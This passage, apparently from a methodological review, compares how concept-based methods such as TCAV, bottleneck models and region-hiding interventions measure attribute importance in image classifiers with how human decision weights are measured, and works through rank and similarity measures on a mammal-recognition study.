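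Within one photograph, the sigmoid shrinks the gradients of all the attributes by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Averages over many photographs are less reliable because this factor differs between photographs. If both ratings are 4, p is 0.5 and the head's gradient is 0.75, about a hundred times as large as in the first photograph. An average of such gradients therefore depends mainly on the photographs with p near 0.5 and very little on those with p near 0 or 1.

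Taking the gradient of the class score instead of the probability avoids this, since the head's gradient is then always 3. It does not help when something inside the network levels off, as with the head rating that stopped counting above 5. Averaging the gradient along a path does help. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline at which the probability is 0.5, Schrouff and colleagues derive

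ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5),

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the layer's weights. At p = 0.9975, a perfectly aligned attribute gets 0.4975, almost the maximum. The squared cosine makes the method sensitive to poor CAVs, however, because one that is 60 degrees off gets only a quarter of the value. With too few pictures, CAVs do go astray. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of pictures from 30 per activation to 0.1, the gap in ICS between a network that used an attribute and one that did not fell from 45% to 15%.

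### Correlated attributes

When two attributes usually occur together, a network can learn one of them and use it to predict the other. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher tested this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, using computer-generated pictures of solid shapes. They trained networks to report which of six shapes each picture contained. In one version, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together in the training pictures. On test pictures where the two occurred independently, the networks were right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1%. The output labelled "icosphere" had apparently become a second torus detector, so any decision weight on it would be a weight for the torus. With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere fell only once the correlation reached about 0.9, but with less training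 data it fell at lower correlations.

Heidemann and colleagues trained a network to predict 112 attributes of birds from photographs, then edited the bill out of one photograph. The network still predicted attributes of the bill, such as its colour and length, with high confidence. It predicted two of them with high confidence even when the whole head was removed.

CAVs can mix attributes too. If a network uses only the outline, its gradient might be (0, 1), with the head first and the outline second. But if the pictures researchers collected for "head" also tend to show a clear outline, the head's CAV might be (0.6, 0.8). The head's derivative is then 0.8, compared with 1 for the outline, even though the network does not use the head. Computing the weights jointly separates the two attributes only if the network represents them separately.

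Lower accuracy on images that contain only one of the two attributes is a warning sign, but it can point to the wrong attribute. On German traffic signs, where the digits 1 and 2 often appear together, Heidemann and colleagues found this drop for the 2 and hardly any for the 1. But when they edited the 2 out of the signs, the predictions for both digits changed, while editing out the 1 changed neither by much. They suspect other correlated features were involved.

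### Layers, pictures and random seeds

A concept weight also depends on choices unrelated to the network's behaviour, such as the layer where it is measured. In the network that sorted bars by orientation, colour had a positive influence in the first two layers and a negative one in the third. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which CAVs from different layers are inconsistent, which helps explain why they can lead to opposite conclusions. Because layers are nonlinear, the same change to one layer's activations can have different effects on the next layer's activations for different images, in which case no single direction in the next layer corresponds to that change.

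The pictures used to define the attribute matter at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 attributes in a single network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with each of two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their attributes well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same attribute was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A regression of the network's predictions on the attributes was just as unstable. With ADE20k, the leading attributes for "hockey arena" included the grandstand, the goal and the ice rink, but with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections explain the instability (dogs appear in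 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k), and they recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data.

They also found that many attributes are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale where 100% is perfect, a simple classifier's median score was 2.3% for the attributes of birds and 65.9% for the species. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably does not recognise bathrooms by their toilets. But bad labels may explain some of this gap. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) inspected a repackaged version of another collection that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used, and discarded 27 of its 170 attributes because the pictures were mislabelled.

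According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of pictures N grows, but the variance of the TCAV score does not necessarily fall with it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the variance of the score first fell and then levelled off as the number of random pictures grew. The paper attributes this to some images of the class whose directional derivatives are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips their sign. These flips affect the score because TCAV counts only signs.

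### Leakage

Weights can also mislead in a bottleneck model, even though it has an explicit number for each attribute. That number is usually a degree of confidence rather than a yes or no, so its decimals can carry other information. Suppose a model has to tell zebras from horses, and the only attributes in its bottleneck are head and outline. In training, it might learn to signal stripes through the head value, giving 0.91 for horses and 0.93 for zebras. Both values mean "yes, a horse-like head", but a weight of 500 on the head in the zebra score turns the difference into 10 points. The head would then rank first for "zebra", although the model is using the stripes.

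Heidemann and colleagues summarise two studies of this leak. Margeloiu and colleagues found it in bottleneck models whose two halves are trained together, and Mahinpei and colleagues extended the claim to all models that pass on degrees of confidence. In the zebra example, rounding each value to 0 or 1 would remove the leak. Painting out the stripes and checking whether the value for the head changes would expose it.

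### Changing the attribute itself

Painting out the stripes is an intervention: it changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the image as it was. The causal concept effect is the average result of doing this over many images,

effect = average output with the attribute set to present − average output with it set to absent.

This differs from comparing photographs that happen to have the attribute with photographs that lack it. If most horses in a collection stand on grass, the horse score will be higher for photographs with grass, even if the network ignores grass. Adding or removing grass in the same photographs would leave the score unchanged. Schrouff and colleagues take the idea from Goyal, Shalit and Kim, who proposed to produce the altered images with a generative network. With the bars, they could simply draw each picture again in the other colour. (Their 0.0011 averages the absolute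 changes, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out.)

Interventions can test whether an internal value tracks the attribute it is labeled with, or whether the class decision depends on that attribute. Heidemann and colleagues test the first with *concept removal accuracy*, the share of correctly detected attributes that the network stops detecting after someone removes them from the image. Testing the second requires checking whether the class output changes.

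Tokas and colleagues automated the second kind of test. Their method, Hide and Seek, uses a model that matches images with text to find the 50 pictures that best show an attribute such as "smiling". It then locates the patches that match the attribute, hides them, and records how much the class probability falls. The attribute's global weight is the average fall across the pictures divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

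They compared the resulting rankings with a reference made by blacking out each attribute's region, using existing outlines for faces and machine-generated ones for objects and scenes. The table gives the range of rank correlations with this reference across three networks. PCBM trains a bottleneck model to imitate the network and reads off the bottleneck model's weights.

| Method | Faces | Objects and scenes |
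|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| PCBM (three versions) | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors Hide and Seek, because the reference also comes from hiding attributes. TCAV measures a different quantity, how consistently the class score rises with an attribute, so some of its disagreement with the reference is not error. Hide and Seek's low figures are more surprising, because it hides the same attributes as the reference, yet the two agree at only about 0.3 on objects and scenes.

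To answer the objection, they ran a test that does not use the reference. They added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a new network at each rate. As the networks came to rely on the block, the weights of the real attributes should have shrunk. For Hide and Seek, the correlation with this expected pattern was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on objects and scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was statistically significant. The description of the test is inconsistent about the number of rates (4 or 11) and which accuracy figure the weights were correlated with, so the exact values need checking. The test also concerns the average size of the weights, not their order.

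Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, tested the first kind of claim, that an attribute's value comes from the attribute. They divided each of 40 retinal photographs into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them. They then recorded how this changed what two systems reported about lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The systems were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a model that answers questions about pictures.

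A second model, which predicted these changes from the pattern of hidden regions, explained 85% of their variation for MedSAM and 51% for the question-answering model. Predictable changes are not necessarily the right ones, however. Mollapour and colleagues also checked whether an attribute's value changed more when they hid more of the evidence for it. In one version of the analysis, this correlation was significant in only 3 of 12 combinations of attribute and image collection for MedSAM. For the question-answering model, it was significant only for blood vessels, in all four collections, at 0.58 to 0.71. Adding a logo to the image also changed which evidence mattered for MedSAM's blood vessels, and the explanations before and after overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.43. These results suggest that an attribute's value can be unreliable before it is given any weight. They don't measure how much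 lesions or vessels count towards a diagnosis, since neither system was making one.

### Where interventions fail

Whatever fills a hidden region can affect the output by itself. Tokas and colleagues note that a flat black patch looks unnatural, while blurring leaves much of the original colour. They therefore try up to seven kinds of filling for each image and keep the one that best removes the attribute according to the image-text model, so the result depends on that model. It also depends on the choice of pictures. On one network, the correlation with the reference fell from 0.62 to 0.46 when the pictures came from a different collection of faces, partly because its tight crops often cut off hats, necklaces and hairlines.

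Some attributes, such as lighting, do not occupy a particular region of the image that can be hidden. Other attributes cannot change independently. For example, hiding an animal's head also changes its outline, so both attributes contribute to the drop in the class score, and no choice of fill for the hidden region can separate their contributions.

Removing an attribute from the activations instead of the image avoids visible patches, but the new activations may not correspond to an image without the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues moved an image's activations across the CAV's boundary, which flipped the attribute's prediction, and then looked for an image that would produce the new activations. That image could look identical to the original, and the network's prediction did not change.

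Interventions that remove one attribute at a time can also miss attributes the model uses, because another attribute may be enough to keep the classification the same. Suppose "not a horse" scores 10 instead of 20, and the head and outline ratings are both 8. The horse score is 40. It falls to 16 without the head and 24 without the outline, so the probability of "horse" stays above 0.99 when either is removed. When both are removed, the probability falls to almost zero. Tokas and colleagues saw this pattern in a network that finds crop fields from two satellite images, one from planting time and one from harvest. Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in either image had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large one. They conclude that the network has learned that such areas change with the seasons, but a simpler explanation is that either image was enough.

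### Minimum checks

Before setting a concept weight beside a human weight, researchers should check at least the following.

1. **The label is right.** The network's representation of the attribute should work on images where the attribute appears without its usual companions, and it should stop reporting the attribute once someone removes it.
2. **The weight beats chance.** Schrouff and colleagues refit each CAV on shuffled labels, ten times for each of 100 resampled sets of pictures. The comparison has to include the weights themselves, because colour in the bars experiment would easily pass a test of how well its CAV classifies.
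3. **The order is stable.** It should hold across other pictures, random seeds and nearby layers. Researchers should report how often it holds, since an average of 0.5 can come from scores that are all 0 or 1. If the head outranks the outline in only 60% of the runs, there is no settled ranking to compare with people's.
4. **A large change agrees with the gradient.** Removing the attribute, with at least two kinds of filling, should confirm which attributes matter most and which hardly matter. This catches both saturation and attributes that the network encodes but does not use.
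5. **Overlapping attributes also get a joint test.** If the head and the outline cannot change separately, a single weight for the pair is more defensible than a ranking of one above the other.

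## How human decision weights are measured

Researchers need to measure human weights as carefully as the model's, because a person's weight for an attribute also depends on the method used to measure it. Stated and revealed weights each have several measurement methods, which produce different kinds of numbers.

### Ranking, rating and dividing points

The simplest method is to ask people to rank the attributes by importance, as the 79 people in Wang and Zhu's mammal survey did. A ranking doesn't show how much more important one attribute is than another, so someone who thinks the head matters slightly more than the outline gives the same ranking as someone who thinks it matters ten times as much. To compare a ranking with a model's shares, researchers have to turn the ranks into scores, and the result depends on the rule they use.

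Suppose a person ranks the head first, then the outline, the legs and the torso. The rank-sum rule gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and divides by the total of 10. The rank-order centroid rule averages all the sets of weights that add up to 1 and fit the ranking. With n attributes, the weight of the attribute at rank r is

(1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n).

| Attribute | Rank | Rank-sum | Rank-order centroid |
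|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Outline | 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Legs | 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Torso | 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A network that gave the head a share of 0.45 would rely on it more than this person does if the person's weights are calculated with the rank-sum rule, but less if they are calculated with the centroid rule.

Ratings show how much each attribute matters to a person, but only roughly. On a scale from 1 to 9, a person can give every attribute a 9, and an 8 need not mean twice as much as a 4. Dividing 100 points among the attributes forces people to trade one off against another and gives each attribute a share of the total. However, the shares depend on which attributes researchers list, since any points people give to an added attribute must come from the others.

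Besides asking for percentages, Cash and Oppenheimer had participants rate each school attribute from 1 to 9. In three of their studies, the ratings correlated with the revealed weights at 0.38 to 0.40, and the percentages at 0.48 to 0.54. The percentages had the higher correlation in all three, although the difference was not statistically significant in any single study.

All these methods let each person decide what "important" means. One person may call the head important because a small change to it would change her classification (sensitivity), and another because he could not classify without it (necessity). The psychologist Amos Tversky, describing research on choice, pointed out that people give systematically different answers even when two ways of asking should be equivalent.

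### Policy capturing

A researcher can estimate a person's weights without asking for them, by collecting many of the person's judgements and fitting a regression that predicts them from the attributes. This method, called policy capturing or judgement analysis, grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In that model, a judge cannot observe the thing to be judged, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, and has to infer it from imperfect cues. One regression predicts the truth from the cues and measures how informative each cue is. A second predicts the judge's answers from the same cues and measures how much the judge relies on each. The judge's weights come from the second regression, so a cue can have a large weight without being informative.

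Suppose a person looks at four pictures and rates from 0 to 100 how likely each animal is to be a horse. She gives 90 when both the head and the outline look like a horse's, 60 when only the head does, 40 when only the outline does, and 10 when neither does. The regression is then

rating = 10 + 50 × head + 30 × outline,

where each attribute is 1 or 0. Her weights are 50 and 30 points, or shares of 0.625 and 0.375. These coefficients are rates of change, which makes them the closest human counterpart to a gradient. Researchers can also run the same regression on a model's class scores for the same pictures, so that both sets of weights come from one method.

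This works only if the attributes vary separately. If the collection had only the pictures rated 90 and 10, any two weights that add up to 80 would fit equally well. Real judgements are noisy, so a person has to make many of them. A plain linear regression also misses rules such as "the outline matters only when the head is hidden".

Much of this work has been on doctors. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) used multiple linear regression to study when general practitioners prescribed certain drugs and how they judged patients' risk of coronary heart disease.

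### Conjoint designs

In a conjoint design, people choose among invented items whose attributes are set by researchers, who can combine them in ways that are rare in natural items. Cash and Oppenheimer generated the levels of their schools' attributes at random, but in some studies they ruled out a few combinations that would seem unrealistic, such as the lowest pass rate on state tests with the highest average college-entrance score. Attributes are harder to vary independently in animals. For example, if an artist puts a horse's head on a cow's body, the outline changes too.

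As before, an attribute's weight is the range of its utilities divided by the sum of all the attributes' ranges. If the ranges are 3 for the head, 2 for the outline and 1 for the legs, the weights are 50, 33 and 17 percent. If the researchers had offered only fairly similar heads, the head's range might have been 1, and the weights would have been 25, 50 and 25 percent, even though the person's tastes were the same.

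Cash and Oppenheimer had 35 levels to estimate (seven attributes with five levels each) and only 14 choices per person. They used a statistical method that supplements each person's choices with information from the other participants. This gives more accurate estimates from little data, but it pulls each person's weights towards the average, so people can look more alike than they are.

### Hiding attributes and counting errors

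Researchers can also test people the way they test networks, by removing part of the picture. If a person misclassifies 4% of whole animals, 28% of animals without heads and 8% of animals without legs, the head's weight is 24 percentage points and the legs' weight is 4. These weights measure how much the person's accuracy depends on each attribute, so they are related to necessity.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe two versions of the test in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. Researchers can hide the regions that are supposed to matter and see whether people do worse, or show only those regions and see whether people can still name the class. In their own experiments, they used the second version and recorded reaction times as well as errors. Reaction times are useful because people make few errors on clear photographs, and a slower correct answer may still indicate that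 an attribute is missing.

Attributes that overlap or can substitute for each other cause the same difficulties with people as with networks. People may also adapt during the test, so that after seeing a hundred headless animals they look at the legs more than they normally would.

### Whether people know their own weights

Researchers cannot rely on asking people for their decision weights, because stated weights do not always match revealed ones. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories instead of observing its causes. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason,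 and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

The stocking study found one influence that people missed, but it did not measure weights. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who read the study as evidence against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, is closer to a comparison of weights. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five things, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They judged the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each of the five things had influenced each judgement. For intelligence, the average reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31,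 0.14 and 0.11. Other people, who guessed how such things would affect them without seeing the file, were about as accurate for all four qualities. Correlations over five points are rough, but the women seem to have reported the influences accurately only where common sense would have predicted them.

In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of the weights judges say they use and the weights estimated statistically from their judgments. They found that judges tend to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on the few major ones. For example, someone whose estimated weights are 70, 20, 7 and 3 might report 40, 30, 20 and 10. The two sets rank the attributes in the same order and correlate at 0.90, yet the first attribute's weight is off by 30 points. A correlation can therefore make stated weights look more accurate than they are.

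Later studies of doctors found something similar. Harries reports that doctors tended to overrate certain cues. She tested whether the doctors knew their real weights but could not put them into words, and whether the gap between their stated and real weights was an artefact of fitting a linear model. She rejected both explanations.

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, asked 32 family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. The doctors recognised their stated policy no better than the policy that regression had produced from their decisions. In a second study, the researchers recorded which information 30 doctors selected while deciding whether to prescribe. The selections resembled the doctors' ratings of what had influenced them, but not the regression weights. The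 doctors may have known which information they paid attention to and assumed that it had changed their decisions.

Harries and Harvey (2000), in *Taking advice, using information and knowing what you are doing*, suggest two other possible reasons for inaccurate stated weights. Researchers usually ask for the weights only once, after all the judgements, and people may describe how they think they ought to judge instead of how they did.

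Given this background, the results of Morris and colleagues were surprising. Their participants each made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted the full weighted sum and several shortcuts to each participant's choices. The shortcuts included using a single attribute and counting all the relevant attributes equally. They then correlated each participant's nine stated weights with the nine fitted ones. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which makes a high correlation easy to get, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them.

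| Average correlation within a person | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average of 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

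The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. So participants, unlike the readers of the job file, knew something about their own weights that an outsider could not work out from their choices. But an observer with no access to their thoughts could still match much of their accuracy, at least for homes.

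### Reconciling the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people were asked to report. Morris and colleagues showed participants every attribute in a table and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what had influenced them, and found the effect of a stocking's position by accident. People can be good at reporting how they traded size against location and still be unaware of an influence that was not among the listed attributes.

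Revealed weights also depend on the decision rule the researcher assumes. Much of the early work assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but most people in the studies by Morris and colleagues did not. Fitting the wrong rule produces wrong revealed weights, which make an accurate report look inaccurate. This cannot explain every inaccurate report, since Harries ruled out the linear model as the cause of the doctors' errors.

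The result also depends on whether the correlation is computed within each person or across people. Suppose Ann's revealed weights for head, outline and legs are 60, 30 and 10, and she states 50, 30 and 20. Ben's revealed weights are 50, 30 and 20, and he states 60, 30 and 10. Each person's stated and revealed weights correlate at more than 0.99. But Ann relied on the head more than Ben did and reported relying on it less, so the correlation across people for the head would be negative. Morris and colleagues used within-person correlations, which are high when people know which attributes matter more to them, such as the head over the legs. Cash and Oppenheimer used across-person correlations, which depend on people knowing how their weights differ from other people's. The same self-knowledge can therefore produce a high correlation in one study and a low one in the other.

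Errors in stated weights can be large enough to matter in practice. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that 16% to 21% of choices would have been different if people had used the weights they stated. Three of their four average correlations are within the 0.40 to 0.70 range typical of earlier comparisons between ways of measuring weights, and the fourth, 0.34, is below it.

Some recent evidence is less favourable. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed most important from their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. Twenty-seven choices are few for ranking nine attributes, so some of the mismatches are probably errors in the weights estimated from those choices. Researchers cannot give people known weights in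 advance, as *Self-Interpretability* did with language models, so they always have to check one estimate against another.

None of these studies tested how people recognise animals. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when it is not presented explicitly, and a photograph of a horse does not list the horse's attributes. People also recognise a horse almost instantly, without any sense of weighing attributes. A person's ranking of head, torso, legs and outline is therefore best treated as a theory about what distinguishes mammals, which may or may not describe how that person recognises them.

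### Marked regions, gaze and labels

Researchers who want human weights for images often have other kinds of data instead, such as image regions that people outlined or clicked, recordings of where people looked, or lists of the attributes they saw.

A drawn region shows where something relevant is, but not how much it matters or which property of it matters. A circle around a zebra's neck could refer to the stripes, the mane or the shape. If researchers weight regions by area, a torso counts for more than an eye because it is bigger.

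When people are asked what matters to a classification, they may also leave out information they use. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people ranked 50 segments of a scene photograph by relevance. They chose the main object first. Other people then tried to name the scene as the segments were revealed one at a time. They needed more segments when the order came from the human rankings than when it came from a method for explaining a neural network, which included more of the background. So the people naming the scenes relied on context that the people ranking the segments had not thought to select. Müller and colleagues caution that the procedure may partly explain the result, because someone asked for the most relevant segments will naturally start with the object.

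Eye tracking does not rely on people's own reports, but people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at anything conspicuous, whether or not it helps. They may also look longest at the part that is hardest to make out. And they can look at something without using it, just as the doctors selected information that did not then influence their decisions.

A network's measured similarity to people also depends on whether researchers record where people look or ask them to draw the regions. In a 2023 study, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues found that the regions people deliberately drew were more similar to the network's heat maps than the regions they looked at. Neither method measures the weights people use in their decisions.

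In the later experiments, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people and a network only selected regions of an image, which came from people's gaze, people's drawing and two methods for explaining the network. People and the network performed largely alike on the regions from the explanation methods, but differently on the regions from gaze and drawing. A region that helps a person recognise an image may therefore not help a network, so researchers need to test it on both.

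Labels are an even less direct measure of weights. If annotators mark "head" as present in all 100 photographs of mammals, the label cannot help to tell one mammal from another. The differences between the heads matter, but the label does not record them. Stripes might be present in only five of the photographs and still decide the answer in all five.

### What averaging hides

Most comparisons use one set of human weights, averaged over many people, but the average may not describe any of them. If half the participants used only the head and half used only the outline, the average weight would be 0.5 for each attribute, the same as if every participant had weighted the two equally. This is a realistic worry because many participants in the home studies used a single attribute.

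Averages of rankings have a further problem. Suppose four people rank the attributes as follows.

| Rank | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head | Head | Legs | Torso |
| 2 | Outline | Outline | Outline | Outline |
| 3 | Legs | Torso | Torso | Legs |
| 4 | Torso | Legs | Head | Head |

The rank-sum rule gives the outline the highest average weight, 0.30, and the head 0.25, although nobody ranked the outline first. The centroid rule puts the head first with 0.29 and the outline second with 0.27. Whether a network that relies mostly on the outline agrees with these people therefore depends on the scoring rule, which they did not choose.

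The same attribute can even count in opposite directions for different people. In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) had 20 doctors think aloud about six cases. Some treated a patient's smoking as a reason to prescribe a drug, and others as a reason not to. Averaging signed weights would partly cancel out these opposing effects, and averaging absolute values would hide the disagreement.

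Experts and lay people can differ systematically. In a choice experiment on cholesterol drugs in China, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy*, found that patients gave priority to liver safety and physicians to lowering LDL cholesterol. Preferences also followed distinct patterns within each group, which separate averages for patients and physicians would hide. These are differences in what people want from a drug, but differences in how people identify things may have another cause, such as knowledge. A birdwatcher may know that two species differ only in the bill, while a beginner goes by colour because it is easier to see. A network trained on expert labels could then weight attributes differently from beginners because it had learned from the experts' knowledge.

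However, experience does not necessarily make people better at reporting their weights. In Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, parents of high-school-aged children were no more accurate than a general sample, and Morris and colleagues found no link between accuracy and experience choosing homes or films. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits they measured explained why.

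Weights also depend on the classes being distinguished. Müller and colleagues note that people recognise an object mainly from one part of the image, an indoor scene from how its objects relate to one another, and a landscape from its overall properties. Weights probably also vary within a single group such as mammals. The neck may be enough to identify a giraffe but is little help in telling a horse from a donkey, for which the ears are more useful. Someone asked for one ranking for all mammals has to average over these cases, and may think mostly of the animals that come to mind first. It is safer to ask about particular pairs of classes and to keep each person's weights as well as the average. The individual weights make it possible to check how far people agree with one another before expecting a model to agree with them.

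## Comparing the two rankings, worked through on the mammal study

Wang and Zhu published weights for a network and for people over the same four attributes, so their results can show how each measure of agreement works. A single agreement score from the study may prove little, because the study is early and small and its network is an old design.

### The study

Wang and Zhu wanted a network with features that people would recognise, so they began with a survey. Seventy-nine people helped define four attributes that matter for telling mammals apart (head, torso, leg and shape), and participants then ranked them by importance. For the network, Wang and Zhu collected 2,500 photographs, 500 each of cats, dogs, cows, horses and pandas, and prepared 10,000 pictures that each show one attribute. Annotators marked the pixels belonging to the head, torso and legs. The shape pictures show edges,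 which were extracted with a Laplacian operator, a filter that detects abrupt changes in brightness.

To train the network with its four attribute blocks, Wang and Zhu minimised a weighted sum of three penalties:

total loss = λ × realism loss + μ × similarity loss + η × classification loss.

The similarity loss is the average squared difference between the pixels of an attribute picture and those of the version redrawn from the block's output. The realism loss depends on whether another network can distinguish the redrawn picture from the original. The classification loss is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong animal, and it trains both the attribute blocks and the classifier that uses their outputs.

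Wang and Zhu built this arrangement into three standard image networks. It raised the share of animals classified correctly from 68% to 82% for VGG-11, from 70% to 74% for ResNet-50, and from 76% to 82% for AlexNet. Guessing would score 20%. Wang and Zhu report attribute weights only for VGG, a design from 2014, and they used only 2,500 photographs, while the best-known collection in the field has over a million. The weights therefore describe one small network that misclassified 18% of the animals.

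| | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| People | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Network minus people | −0.22 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Wang and Zhu do not explain how they turned people's sorted lists into shares. They cannot have used the rank-sum rule, which gives an attribute at most 0.40 even if everyone ranks it first. The shares may be the proportions of people who put each attribute first. Among 79 people, votes of 35, 17, 13 and 14 would give exactly the published figures after rounding. This is only a guess, since other rules could produce the same numbers. If it is right, 44 of the 79 people did not put the head first, and the other three attributes are within four votes of each other. Another 79 people could easily have put those three in a different order.

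### Computing the agreement

People's order is head, torso, shape, leg. The network's is shape, leg, and then head and torso tied.

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of weights. It is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tied attributes share the average of their places, so the network's head and torso both get 3.5. For head, torso, leg and shape, the ranks are

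people: 1, 2, 4, 3

network: 3.5, 3.5, 2, 1.

Subtracting the average rank of 2.5 from each rank, multiplying the two deviations for each attribute and adding the products gives −3.5. Dividing this by √(5 × 4.5), where 5 and 4.5 are the two lists' sums of squared deviations, gives −0.74.

Kendall's tau compares the attributes two at a time. Of the six possible pairs, people and the network order one the same way (shape above leg) and four in opposite ways. The network ties the remaining pair, head and torso. The version called tau-b adjusts for ties:

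τ_b = (1 − 4) / √(6 × 5) = −0.55,

where 6 is the number of pairs without a tie in people's ranking and 5 is the number in the network's. Tau-a divides by all six pairs instead, which gives −0.50. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a guide to comparing models with brain activity, recommends tau-a when some of the models under comparison predict ties. The other coefficients are more likely to prefer a simplified model with ties to the true one.

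Top-k overlap is the share of the k heaviest attributes in one ranking that are also among the k heaviest in the other. People's top two are the head and torso, and the network's are shape and leg, so the overlap is 0. This result isn't decisive, because two pairs chosen at random from the four attributes share one attribute on average and share none one time in six.

These measures ignore the sizes of the weights. Pearson's correlation uses them, by comparing how far each weight lies from its list's average, which is 0.25 for both lists here. The products of the deviations add up to −0.0086, and

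r = −0.0086 / √(0.0086 × 0.0500) = −0.41.

Cosine similarity treats the lists as two arrows and measures the angle between them, without subtracting the average first:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²) = 0.2414 / (0.5085 × 0.5477) = 0.87.

The mean absolute gap is the size of the difference between an attribute's two weights, averaged over the four attributes. Here it is (0.22 + 0.00 + 0.07 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.11.

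So the same eight numbers give a strongly negative correlation and a cosine that looks like close agreement. Two artificial sets of weights help show which impression is misleading. One gives every attribute 0.25. The other keeps people's shares but assigns them in reverse order, so leg gets 0.44, shape 0.22, torso 0.18 and head 0.16.

| Agreement with people | Network | Equal weights | People's weights reversed |
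|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −0.74 | undefined | −1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-b | −0.55 | undefined | −1.00 |
| Pearson | −0.41 | undefined | −0.60 |
| Cosine | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.11 | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| Overlap of top two | 0 of 2 | undefined | 0 of 2 |

Equal weights have a higher cosine with people's weights (0.91) than the network's weights do (0.87), and a smaller gap, even though they carry no information about which attributes matter. Even the reversed weights have a cosine of 0.73, because all the shares are positive and the two arrows therefore point in roughly the same direction whatever the order. The network's cosine is therefore not evidence of anything until it is compared with the cosine for equal weights. The network's weights are much closer to equal weights (a cosine of 0.98) than to people's.

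Cosine and the absolute gap also make sense only if a share of 0.22 means the same thing for a network and for a person. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. All but one considered the raw importance values from different methods not directly comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods agreed on the top attributes, their order and their signs. A gradient and a survey surely differ more than two explanation methods do, so rank measures are safer here. Their weakness is that they treat a difference of 0.01 between two shares the same as one of 0.20.

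### Near-ties and short lists

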